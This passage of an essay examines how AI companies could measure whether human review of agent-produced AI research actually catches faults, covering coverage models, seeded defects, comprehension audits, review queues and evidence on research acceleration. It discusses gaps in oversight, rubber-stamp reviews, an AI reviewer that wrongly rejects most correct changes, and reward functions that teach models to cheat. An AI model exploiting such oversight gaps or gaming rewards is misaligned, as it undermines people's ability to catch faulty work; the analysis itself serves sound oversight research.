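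In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). This cannot be compared directly with the September figure, which covered only successful tasks. If *s* is the share of tasks that succeed and *i* is the share of those successes with an intervention, the share that succeed without help is *s* × (1 − *i*). The 46 per cent figure alone therefore does not show how much the agents depend on staff to rescue their work. It could mean that 92 per cent of tasks succeed and staff intervene in half of those, or that 46 per cent succeed and staff intervene in none of those.

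Success also varies by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model to produce answers. An average over both kinds could rise because staff gave agents more of the easier work, so the separate rates are more useful for allocating reviewers. Even a high success rate does not make a task safe to leave unreviewed, because someone still has to find the failures, which at 79 per cent success would be 21 in every 100 checks.

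OpenAI's November update also tracks spending on agents, lines of code changed, the number of experiments and how researchers spend their time. The data on researchers' time could show how many hours go into review, but not what the reviewers found.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require some reporting on how companies use their own models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, companies that have signed the code of practice for the AI Act must describe to the European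 Commission's AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. None of these rules requires a company to report the share of its material changes that people review.

A company can comply with rules on risk without treating automated AI research as a separate subject. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its reporting on incidents and models, has risk tiers for hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It has no tier for automated research, although such research could contribute to several of these dangers.

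Toner and colleagues say the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls on Congress to make such transparency compulsory. Such a law could require companies to report the number of material changes and the number that people formally reviewed. Companies could get the second number from their code systems, but for the first they would have to agree on which changes are material.

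## How can one test whether review changes the outcome?

If a company reported how many material changes it makes and how many of them people formally review, outsiders could calculate its coverage. They still wouldn't know how many faulty changes reviewers stop, which shows whether approval affects what goes through. Companies could estimate that number with methods that airports, software engineers and medical journals have used.

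### A model of what review stops

Let *c* be coverage and *m* the share of reviews that are meaningful. Let *d*₁ be the detection rate of meaningful reviews and *d*₀ the detection rate of the rest, which are mostly rubber-stamping. The share of faulty changes that reviewers stop is then:

*c* × (*m* × *d*₁ + (1 − *m*) × *d*₀)

Suppose people review 80 per cent of a company's material changes, and half of those reviews are meaningful. A meaningful review catches 60 per cent of faulty changes. A rubber-stamp review catches 10 per cent, because even someone who barely looks may notice an obvious fault. Reviewers then catch 35 per cent of the faulty changes they review (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), which is 28 per cent of all faulty changes (0.8 × 0.35). The company could truthfully report that people review 80 per cent of its material changes, even though 72 per cent of the faulty ones get through.

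The model also helps to compare possible improvements.

| What the company changes | Faulty changes stopped |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% |
| People review every change, with no extra time | 30% |
| People review every change, and half the reviews are still meaningful | 35% |
| Meaningful reviews catch 90% of faulty changes instead of 60% | 40% |
| Every review is meaningful, with coverage still at 80% | 48% |

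Full coverage achieves little if reviewers get no extra time. They can still do only 40 meaningful reviews for every 100 changes, so *m* falls to 40 per cent and all the added reviews are rubber stamps.

Above all, the model assumes that faults are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes. If 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, reviewers who cover 800 changes should see 80 of the faulty ones. But if 60 of the faulty changes went unreviewed, reviewers would see only 40 and stop 14. If the company sent its riskiest changes to review, reviewers might see 95 and stop about 33. A company that knows where its faults occur can replace *c* with the share of faulty changes that reach a reviewer. The model also assumes that faults are equally common in changes that get meaningful reviews and changes that get rubber-stamp reviews, although reviewers may save their careful reviews for the changes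 most likely to go wrong.

The model also gives all faults equal weight. Reviewers get credit for catching faults that automatic tests would have caught later, but not for faults that authors fix in advance because they expect a careful reader.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. By oversight they mean understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. They treat a company's capacity for oversight as a separate quantity, because a company may have enough experts and tools but not use them, either to save money or through negligence.

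Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents free researchers to spend more time on review and leave more detailed logs than people do. But they also produce more work to check and can erode reviewers' skills. Because companies and governments may disagree about how much oversight is enough, Chan and colleagues focus on whether the need for it is rising or falling.

Four of their 14 proposed metrics are particularly relevant to human approval.

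| Metric | What the company would record | Limits that Chan and colleagues admit |
|---|---|---|
| AI in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to a decision, such as launching a training run, and how people oversaw it | Answers are subjective, and staff may play down AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including review of AI's work | Time is a poor guide to quality, software misses thinking away from the screen, and tracking raises privacy concerns |
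| Defects by level of review | Faults in AI's output, how people had reviewed it, and when the faults came to light | People disagree about what a defect is, and later checks miss some |
| Permission lists | What agents may do, and which actions need approval | Practice may differ from the rules, and approval may be perfunctory |

Permission lists help estimate *c* because they show which kinds of change can go ahead without a person's approval. The survey of high-stakes decisions covers approvals that the code system does not record. A company could add the survey to the form that people sign before a large training run, asking whether AI proposed the options, analysed the evidence or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged.

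Data on researchers' time can set an upper limit on *m*, because the hours people spent on review limit how many proper checks they could have done. To estimate *m* itself, the company would have to examine a sample of reviews.

The record of defects comes closest to measuring results, and Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort. The company would randomly sample agents' pull requests, data analyses and logs of training runs, and record how severe each defect was and how long it took to discover. These records could make good review look harmful. Suppose 20 of 100 risky changes are faulty, and careful reviewers catch 12 of them. Five of 100 simple changes are also faulty, and nobody reviews those changes. Eight faults would remain in the risky changes and five in the simple ones, even though review caught 12.

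A fair comparison needs similar changes that differ only in how people reviewed them. The company could choose half of its risky changes at random, give each a second, careful reviewer, and count the defects that emerge in each half over the next few months. No change would get less review than before, and any large difference would probably be due to the extra reviewer. This would measure the effect of adding a second review, which may differ from the effect of the first.

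Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag behind events, so a company may have less time to act once the figures look worrying. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and might understate how much they have automated if they fear government intervention. Outside researchers could check some of the results.

### What a rejection rate can hide

Companies already have records of how many changes reviewers reject, but a low rejection rate can mean either that the work is good or that reviewers aren't checking it. Suppose two companies each make 1,000 changes and reject 20. At the first, 20 changes are faulty, and reviewers reject 18 of them along with two sound ones. At the second, 200 are faulty, and reviewers reject only 20 of them. Both companies reject 2 per cent of changes, but two faulty changes get through at the first and 180 at the second.

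A high rejection rate is ambiguous too. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes agents that write their own tools for analysing data from space telescopes. Each new tool goes through automatic checks and then a review by an AI model from a different company than the model that wrote it. Zhou planted 65 defects, of which 47 passed the automatic checks. The AI reviewer stopped 46 of those 47, but it also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. At those rates, if 5 per cent of the changes reaching the reviewer were faulty, it would reject about 60 per cent of all changes, and more than nine in ten of its rejections would be mistakes.

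A human reviewer could catch every faulty change by rejecting everything, so a test of review needs both changes the testers know to be faulty and changes they know to be sound.

### Seeded defects at airports

Airports have planted known faults in real work for many years. In a method called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who presses a button to report it learns immediately that it was a test. Airports typically do this to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags.

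Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items. Those who did better on the projected images were also more likely to find the real items, which is good evidence that planted faults can measure a useful skill.

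However, the screeners detected a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, perhaps because some of the images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that about a third of such images had visual flaws or showed unrealistic situations. Scores at the European airport also rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled or started to recognise the images, since the airport was replacing as few as a tenth of them each year. An AI company should therefore expect the detection rate for seeded defects to be somewhat higher than the rate for real ones, and would need to introduce new defects regularly to compare one year with another.

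Airports also use the scores to decide which screeners need more training, but scoring individuals reliably takes many images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score affects someone's job, and reaching that took 214 images on average. A reviewer who sees 15 material changes a month, 3 per cent of them with seeded defects, would need more than 18 years to see even 100 seeded defects. AI companies should therefore use seeded defects to measure their review process as a whole instead of ranking individual reviewers.

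### Seeded defects in code and research

In software, seeding defects to test review dates back at least to 1972, when Harlan Mills used the method to estimate how many defects a program still contained. Suppose reviewers catch 36 of 60 seeded defects, or 60 per cent, and find 12 real defects in the same changes. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the changes contained about 20 real defects (12 / 0.6), and the reviewers missed about eight.

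A serious weakness of this method is that it depends on realistic artificial faults, which programmers have found very difficult to make, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010). The method has given good estimates for errors that are easy to find but poor ones for errors that are hard to find. In AI research, the errors that are hard to find may matter most. An example is a reward function that works in every test but teaches a model to cheat.

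With 36 of 60 seeds found, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 47 to 71 per cent. If the company placed the seeds at random among all its reviewed changes, this rate can replace the whole bracket in the model, so nobody has to decide which reviews were meaningful. With coverage of 80 per cent, reviewers would stop about 48 per cent of faulty changes, or between 38 and 57 per cent given the uncertainty in the detection rate. Narrowing the interval for the detection rate to plus or minus 5 percentage points would take about 370 seeds.

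This calculation requires 60 independent results. If six reviewers each look at the same ten defects, the company also has 60 results, but one unusually easy defect could raise the score six times, once for each reviewer. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, had this problem when testing AI reviewers three times on each of eight cases. One method of review seemed clearly better than another when Kwon counted the results as 24 independent trials (p = 0.017, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large by chance alone). Correcting for the repeats raised p to 0.0625, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

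The choice of defects can matter more than their number. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on the model and on how obscure the code's subject was. One function used the wrong method to estimate values between known points. In all five reviews, the AI complained that the function assumed the data was sorted, then declared the code correct. A company should therefore count a defect as found only if the reviewer identifies the actual fault. To make the planted defects more realistic, it could base them on faults its own reviewers have missed.

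Testers can also plant errors in research reports, where a missed error may do more harm than a bug. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment with more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers, which *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* identifies as reports of clinical trials. On average, reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine. An AI company could remove a failed run from an agent's summary and see whether anyone notices. Its reviewers might do better than the journal's, because they can open the original data and repeat the experiment.

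A fault planted in real research could be merged by mistake. To prevent this, someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted faults, and the code system should block them from being merged even after a reviewer approves. Like airport screeners, reviewers should know that the company plants tests, but not where. They may then read more carefully, which is welcome, but a detection rate from one month of testing may not hold once the tests stop. Planting too many faults would also distort the result, because people find faults more easily when faults are common.

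Another method, capture-recapture, uses only real faults. Suppose two people independently review the same changes. One finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults, so the second reviewer's 15 faults are probably about half of the total, or about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) notes that good estimates require at least four inspectors. The estimate will still be too low if some faults are so hard to find that everyone misses them.

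### How much people need to understand

Seeded defects show whether reviewers find the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. To catch unfamiliar faults, they need to understand the work. In *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding a person needs for their oversight to be meaningful. It consists of three abilities: testing an AI's output instead of judging whether it sounds right, reconstructing the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognising when to stop the work and call for help. Being strong in one does not make up for lacking another.

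Lin and colleagues would test these abilities without AI assistance. A software engineer might have to diagnose a planted bug, explain what a program assumes about its data, or trace the cause of a past failure. Lin and colleagues don't expect engineers to memorise programming syntax or do all the work by hand.

Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once people's understanding falls below the threshold, because AI makes up for gaps in their knowledge during routine work and nobody notices a problem until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure where the threshold lies or show that the decline is sudden. A company can still use the tests. If people fail them, the paper suggests automating less of the task, adding a second reviewer, or giving the responsibility to a team that can handle it.

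The same idea can apply to executives. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a register in which decision-makers list what they don't understand and whether their decision depends on it. In one sample entry, the person knows what a set of oversight controls is for but doesn't understand the evidence that the controls work. Since the decision depends on that evidence, the person must learn more, have good grounds for relying on someone else, or not decide.

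### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose enforcing a standard of understanding through comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a contribution, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. If nobody can explain an important part of the work, the company would have to stop relying on it until someone can.

The auditors would preferably come from outside the company and work inside it for months, with access to code, documents and plans. They choose which contributions to examine, within an agreed budget. They choose some because of warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have dwindled. They should choose others at random, so that they can draw conclusions about the company as a whole. The auditors prepare without telling the contributors. Unless they selected the contribution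 at random, they can drop an audit if they find good evidence of understanding, or little risk, and explain why in a short report.

Contributors get too little notice of the audit meeting to learn what they should already have known. In up to about 90 minutes, auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results were, and they follow up on weak answers. Contributors can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or compose answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work.

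At least one contributor must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, the behaviour of the code and the research process, but good familiarity is enough for the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain a large model's behaviour beyond what the field understands.

| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can answer adequately on every important aspect | Optional recommendations |
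| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical part, or one left by a colleague's departure | A manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | One critical gap, or poor understanding of an important part | The company pauses any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem |

If a team doesn't hold the meeting in time, the company must apply the same restrictions as for a failure until the team holds it. After repeated failures, a unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

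The paper illustrates the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team has built a program that tries out many training settings and passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader says that the program ignores runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where it does this, a colleague finds that it instead fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished model could therefore be chosen as the best because of a filled-in score, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although colleagues had reviewed every pull request.

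In the other case, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. The engineer can't justify this but understands the problem when the auditor raises it, and the team passes with a recommendation to be more rigorous. A pass therefore doesn't mean the research is correct. In terms of the model, the audits check a condition for a high *d*₁, while seeded defects measure *d*₁ itself. The audits also question the people who did the work, who may not be the people who approved it. To learn about approval, a company would have to invite the reviewers as well.

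### How many audits a company needs

If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25 per cent, the chance that 17 audits find at least one failure is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or just over 99 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits in three months a modest number, though rarer failures take more audits to find.

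| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers apply to finding a single failure, and one failure in 17 audits leaves the overall rate very uncertain. Even 17 passes would rule out only failure rates above about 16 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The formula also assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one. If they recognised only 60 per cent, a true failure rate of 25 per cent would look like 15 per cent, and the chance of finding a failure in 17 audits would fall to about 94 per cent. The audits would still detect a widespread loss of understanding quite well, which is their main purpose, but they could easily miss one dangerous project that nobody understands.

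### Objections to the audits

Bodkin and colleagues welcome AI review as an additional safeguard, but would require humans to understand the work until a company can make a strong safety case for doing without that understanding. Some critics may doubt that it is needed, since AI reviewers are improving quickly. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the automatic check caught far more than people did. That test doesn't settle the matter, because recognising an obviously dangerous command is much easier than judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

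Contributors might also cram for the meeting or secretly use AI during it. Short notice and unplanned follow-up questions make both harder, and auditors can fail a team they suspect of cheating. But auditors could suspect a team wrongly, or mistake nerves or poor English for ignorance. Under the proposal, they should make allowances for anxiety, disability and language, and repeat each answer back to check that they have understood it.

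The audits could turn individual researchers into scapegoats. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues make understanding a collective duty and forbid companies to punish people because of an audit, including in performance reviews. That should help, but some pressure would remain. If one engineer's answer holds up a release, colleagues will know whose answer it was, and the engineer may be reluctant to admit ignorance next time.

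The auditors' independence is harder to secure. Internal auditors may face pressure not to delay a release, and outside auditors may depend on the company for income or access. There are few AI companies to audit and few people with the expertise to do it. The proposal's strongest remedy is a law that requires audits and stops companies from choosing their auditors, but no such law exists. A company under competitive pressure could weaken a voluntary scheme, for example by cutting the number of audits.

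No AI company has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues outline a three-month trial of 22 audits with no binding consequences. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of company staff's, not counting preparatory training and access. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and one criterion for success is that they agree at least 90 per cent of the time.

If the trial found few gaps, that could mean the company's staff understand their work well or that the auditors are bad at spotting ignorance. Bodkin and colleagues concede that they couldn't tell which from their pilot. A company could find out by testing the auditors with something like a seeded defect. Some volunteers would present a project they knew only from an AI's summary, others would present work they had done themselves, and the auditors would have to tell them apart.

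## How far does waiting for humans slow AI research?

Seeded defects and comprehension audits test whether people can stop bad work, but not how much time approval adds. The added time depends on how long everything else takes.

Suppose one research cycle, from an idea to a result that the company adopts, takes ten days. People account for three of those days, including time spent waiting for approval, and agents and experiments take the other seven. Removing the human part would make research at most 10/7, or about 1.43, times as fast. Now suppose better AI cuts the seven days to one. The cycle then takes four days, and removing the same three days would make research four times as fast.

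If people take *h* days and everything else takes *a* days, removing the human part speeds up the cycle by a factor of (*h* + *a*) / *a*.

| Days for agents and experiments | Days for people | Whole cycle | Largest speed-up from removing the human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 days | 1.43 times |
| 3 | 3 | 6 days | 2 times |
| 1 | 3 | 4 days | 4 times |

People take three days per cycle in both the first and last rows, but their share of the cycle grows from 30 to 75 per cent. If they keep taking three days, even infinitely fast agents could only make the original cycle 3.3 times as fast. The parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

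These are upper limits, partly because researchers can work on something else while they wait. A two-day wait delays each project by two days, but the company may still finish as many projects a month. Waiting slows research most when the next experiment depends on the result of the last one.

Review can also save time. Suppose 5 per cent of changes contain a fault that would waste 40 days of work if it reached a training run, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those faults. The average review then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 40, or 1.2 days. If each review takes one day, removing review would slow the company down.

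### When the review queue fills up

The wait for a reviewer also depends on how busy the reviewers are. The simplest standard queueing model treats them as one very fast reviewer who takes changes in order of arrival. It assumes that changes arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that nobody withdraws a change. If the reviewers can together handle *μ* changes a day and an average of *λ* arrive, the average time from submission to decision settles at 1 / (*μ* − *λ*) days, as long as *λ* is smaller than *μ*.

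| Changes arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days | 1 |
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 120 | Keeps rising | Grows by about 20 a day |

Increasing the number of changes from 80 a day to 99, or by about a quarter, makes the delay 20 times as long. Above 100 a day, the backlog grows without limit. At 120 a day, about 600 changes would be waiting after a month, which is six days of work for all the reviewers.

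Treating a team as one fast reviewer underestimates the shortest delays. With ten reviewers who each handle ten changes a day, a review takes a tenth of a day even when there is no queue, and the average delay is 0.12 days at 80 changes a day and 1.06 days at 99. Agents may also submit work in bursts, which lengthens queues. The delay would still rise steeply near capacity, so a company could notice almost no delay from review for months and then have a serious bottleneck after a modest increase in output.

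When agents submit fewer changes than reviewers can handle, human approval delays changes but doesn't reduce how many get through in a month. When agents submit more than that, the reviewers' capacity determines how many changes the company approves, however many agents it runs.

### Ways to shorten the queue

A company with 99 changes to review each day can add reviewers, submit less work, review less thoroughly or let AI do some of the reviewing.

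| Response | Average delay | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Add a tenth more reviewers | 0.09 days | Experts' time, often taken from research |
| Submit 90 changes a day instead of 99 | 0.1 days | Nine changes a day |
| Spend 9 per cent less time on each review | 0.09 days | Probably some missed faults |
| Let AI alone approve 20 of the 99 | 0.05 days | Human coverage falls from 100 to 80 per cent |

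Lighter review is the easiest option to adopt, because nobody has to decide on it. Cutting each review from an hour to 55 minutes removes about nine tenths of the delay, and colleagues would hardly notice the difference. But if the number of changes doubles every year and the number of reviewers stays the same, an hour-long review has to shrink to seven and a half minutes within three years for reviewers to keep up.

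Adding reviewers has the same problem, since their number would have to double every year too. Submitting fewer changes may slow research only slightly if the company drops the least promising ones. AI review can grow with the work, but it shortens the human queue only if people skip some changes or check them less thoroughly because the AI has already reviewed them.

In its June essay, Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as its staff do, they will stop writing code and only review it. If they can't keep up, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". The same essay reports that code review has already become "a new bottleneck". These statements are compatible because a queue can delay engineers before it limits model development as a whole. Anthropic also describes having far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue, so work also piles up outside review.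 The essay gives no waiting times, so its remark about code review is better evidence that staff have noticed a delay than of how long the delay is.

Anthropic has probably already adopted some of these responses. If its engineers spent 10 per cent of their time on review in 2024, reviewing eight times as much code per engineer with the same care for each line would now take 80 per cent of their time.

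### Roughly double the pace at Anthropic

If human review already severely limited AI research, progress at Anthropic should be struggling to speed up. The best outside evidence on its pace is METR's November assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, at its invitation, for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

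METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Unreleased models account for part of the estimate, which was about 1.7 before the latest of them were included, according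 to Mowshowitz.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that such tests have answers a computer can check, and that companies train their models on this kind of problem. Research also requires people to decide which question matters and when to abandon an approach. The objection limits what the estimate covers, but much of AI research, such as writing code and making it run faster, has checkable results.

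Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, progress without its help would have been about 1.2 times that pace.

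Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking much of the reasoning. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Redaction had already affected an earlier account of the company's pace, the August Risk Report, whose public and private versions Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

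The pace at Anthropic roughly doubled despite any delay from human approval, though it might have tripled without that delay. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence that review queues won't soon stop it. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much weight METR gave to review.

### No measurable speed-up at Google DeepMind

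Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) appears to support the opposite conclusion. An internal study at Google DeepMind found no measurable speed-up.

The two findings concern different companies, with different models and ways of working, so both can be right. A speed-up can also be real but too small to measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* roughly estimates that if staff work *L* times as fast and have *C* times as much compute for experiments, research progresses *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45 times as fast. It attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to larger training runs. By these estimates, if AI makes staff 1.5 times as fast and their compute stays the same, research speeds up by 25 per cent and AI progress by about 17 per cent. A study could easily fail to distinguish that from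 ordinary variation between models.

Queues could also hide a speed-up. Suppose an engineer takes two days to write a change, and review takes 0.05 days when 80 changes arrive each day. Agents then halve the writing time, but engineers submit 99 changes a day, and the longer queue stretches review to a full day. The average change now takes two days instead of 2.05. The company produces about a quarter more code, but a study of how long each change takes would show almost no improvement. This might explain Google DeepMind's result, but we don't know that it does.

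### Is computing power the real limit?

The calculation for the ten-day cycle assumed that an experiment could start as soon as people approved it. Many researchers think compute limits progress more than people do. If every chip is busy, an experiment approved sooner just waits longer for chips. Anthropic expects that if AI systems could build their successors on their own, progress would depend entirely on compute and on how quickly the systems found more efficient methods.

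Redwood Research's formula lies between the two views, since people and chips both matter and more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. According to the essay, it is uncertain how much weight each deserves. The table shows what happens if staff work four times as fast with the same compute for experiments.

| Exponent for people | Exponent for compute | Speed of research | Speed of AI progress |
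|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.52 times | 1.34 times |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.14 times | 1.76 times |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.64 times | 2.09 times |

With the middle weights, AI progress would speed up by about 31 per cent if removing every gate made staff twice as fast. That is much less than one might expect from the cycle-time calculation alone.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses similar reasoning in reverse. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers roughly four to nine times as fast, and perhaps about ten times by now, because good ideas get harder to find. Cotra calls this very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Other estimates are much lower. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much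 with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research guessed 1.55 for the same model.

By Amdahl's law, if work speeds up tenfold, the steps that people still do at their old speed took up at most a tenth of the original time. So if Cotra is right, approval either was always a small part of researchers' work or has become much quicker. A company could have made it quicker with better tools or by dropping some checks.

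The growth in Anthropic's code provides another clue. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that eight times as much code implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, if each line is as good as before. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every line of code needed a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code they produced. It rose eightfold, so the other work can't have been such a strict limit. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A reply to Kwa's post suggests that easier coding may let people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. The growth in code is also uncertain evidence about approval, because much of the extra code may be for tools and trials that never needed careful review.

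METR's finding suggests that growth in training compute may not explain why progress sped up, but a shortage of chips for experiments could still limit it now. More money may ease that shortage. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a loop in which revenue pays for more compute, and puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year. But agents also use a lot of compute. According to Udinmwen, some OpenAI researchers' agents run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

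The agents' own ability may be a third limit. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published, which the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars on computing time, and the best achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. If agents can't yet produce good new ideas, much of the time humans spend in a research cycle is productive research, and removing it would leave less work to approve.

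### Measurements that would separate the explanations

AI companies could find out which limit matters most from records they mostly have already, plus one kind of experiment.

| Measurement | If approval is the limit | If compute is the limit | If the agents' ability is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time at each gate | Finished work waits for people, then moves on at once | Approved experiments wait for chips | Waits are short, but people redo much of the work |
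| Idle compute | Chips stand idle or do minor jobs while important work awaits approval | Chips are busy with important experiments | Chips are busy, but few experiments lead anywhere |
| Trial without the gate | Results arrive sooner | The wait moves to the queue for chips | Changes merge sooner, but good results don't |

To measure waiting time, the company would record when a change was ready, when a reviewer opened it and when they decided. It should also record when the chips for the next step became free, so that it doesn't blame the reviewer for time the work would have spent waiting for chips anyway.

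Idle compute can be a misleading measure of how much waiting for approval slows research, because companies rarely leave expensive chips unused. While an important experiment waits, the scheduling software may run a minor one instead, keeping the chips busy. To detect the delay, the company would need to compare the priority of the running jobs with that of the jobs waiting for approval.

The most direct test is to stop requiring approval for some low-risk work, such as changes to the charts on an internal web page. Software would choose half of these changes at random to merge without approval. The company would then compare how soon the work that depended on each change was finished, and how many faults emerged later. If completion times typically vary by about two days either way, the company would need roughly 250 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a half-day saving.

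Letting people choose which changes skip review would spoil the comparison, since they would probably choose the simplest. In February, METR (2026) reported two related problems in its trials of how much AI speeds up programmers. Cutting participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour had probably affected who took part, and records of time spent were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. Timestamps from the code system would avoid the second problem, because they measure how long each change took instead of how long a person worked on it.

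The trial could also underestimate the gate's effect. If half the changes skip review, the other half wait in a shorter queue, so both groups speed up. With 99 changes a day and capacity for 100, removing ten from the queue would cut the delay for the remaining 89 from a day to about 0.09 days. A company could avoid this problem by removing the gate for all low-risk work in randomly chosen weeks, with enough time between them for the backlog to return to normal. It would still learn little about the gates for training recipes or large runs, where a careful review takes longer and a missed fault can waste weeks of computing.

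## Can a minimum share of reviewed changes work as a threshold?

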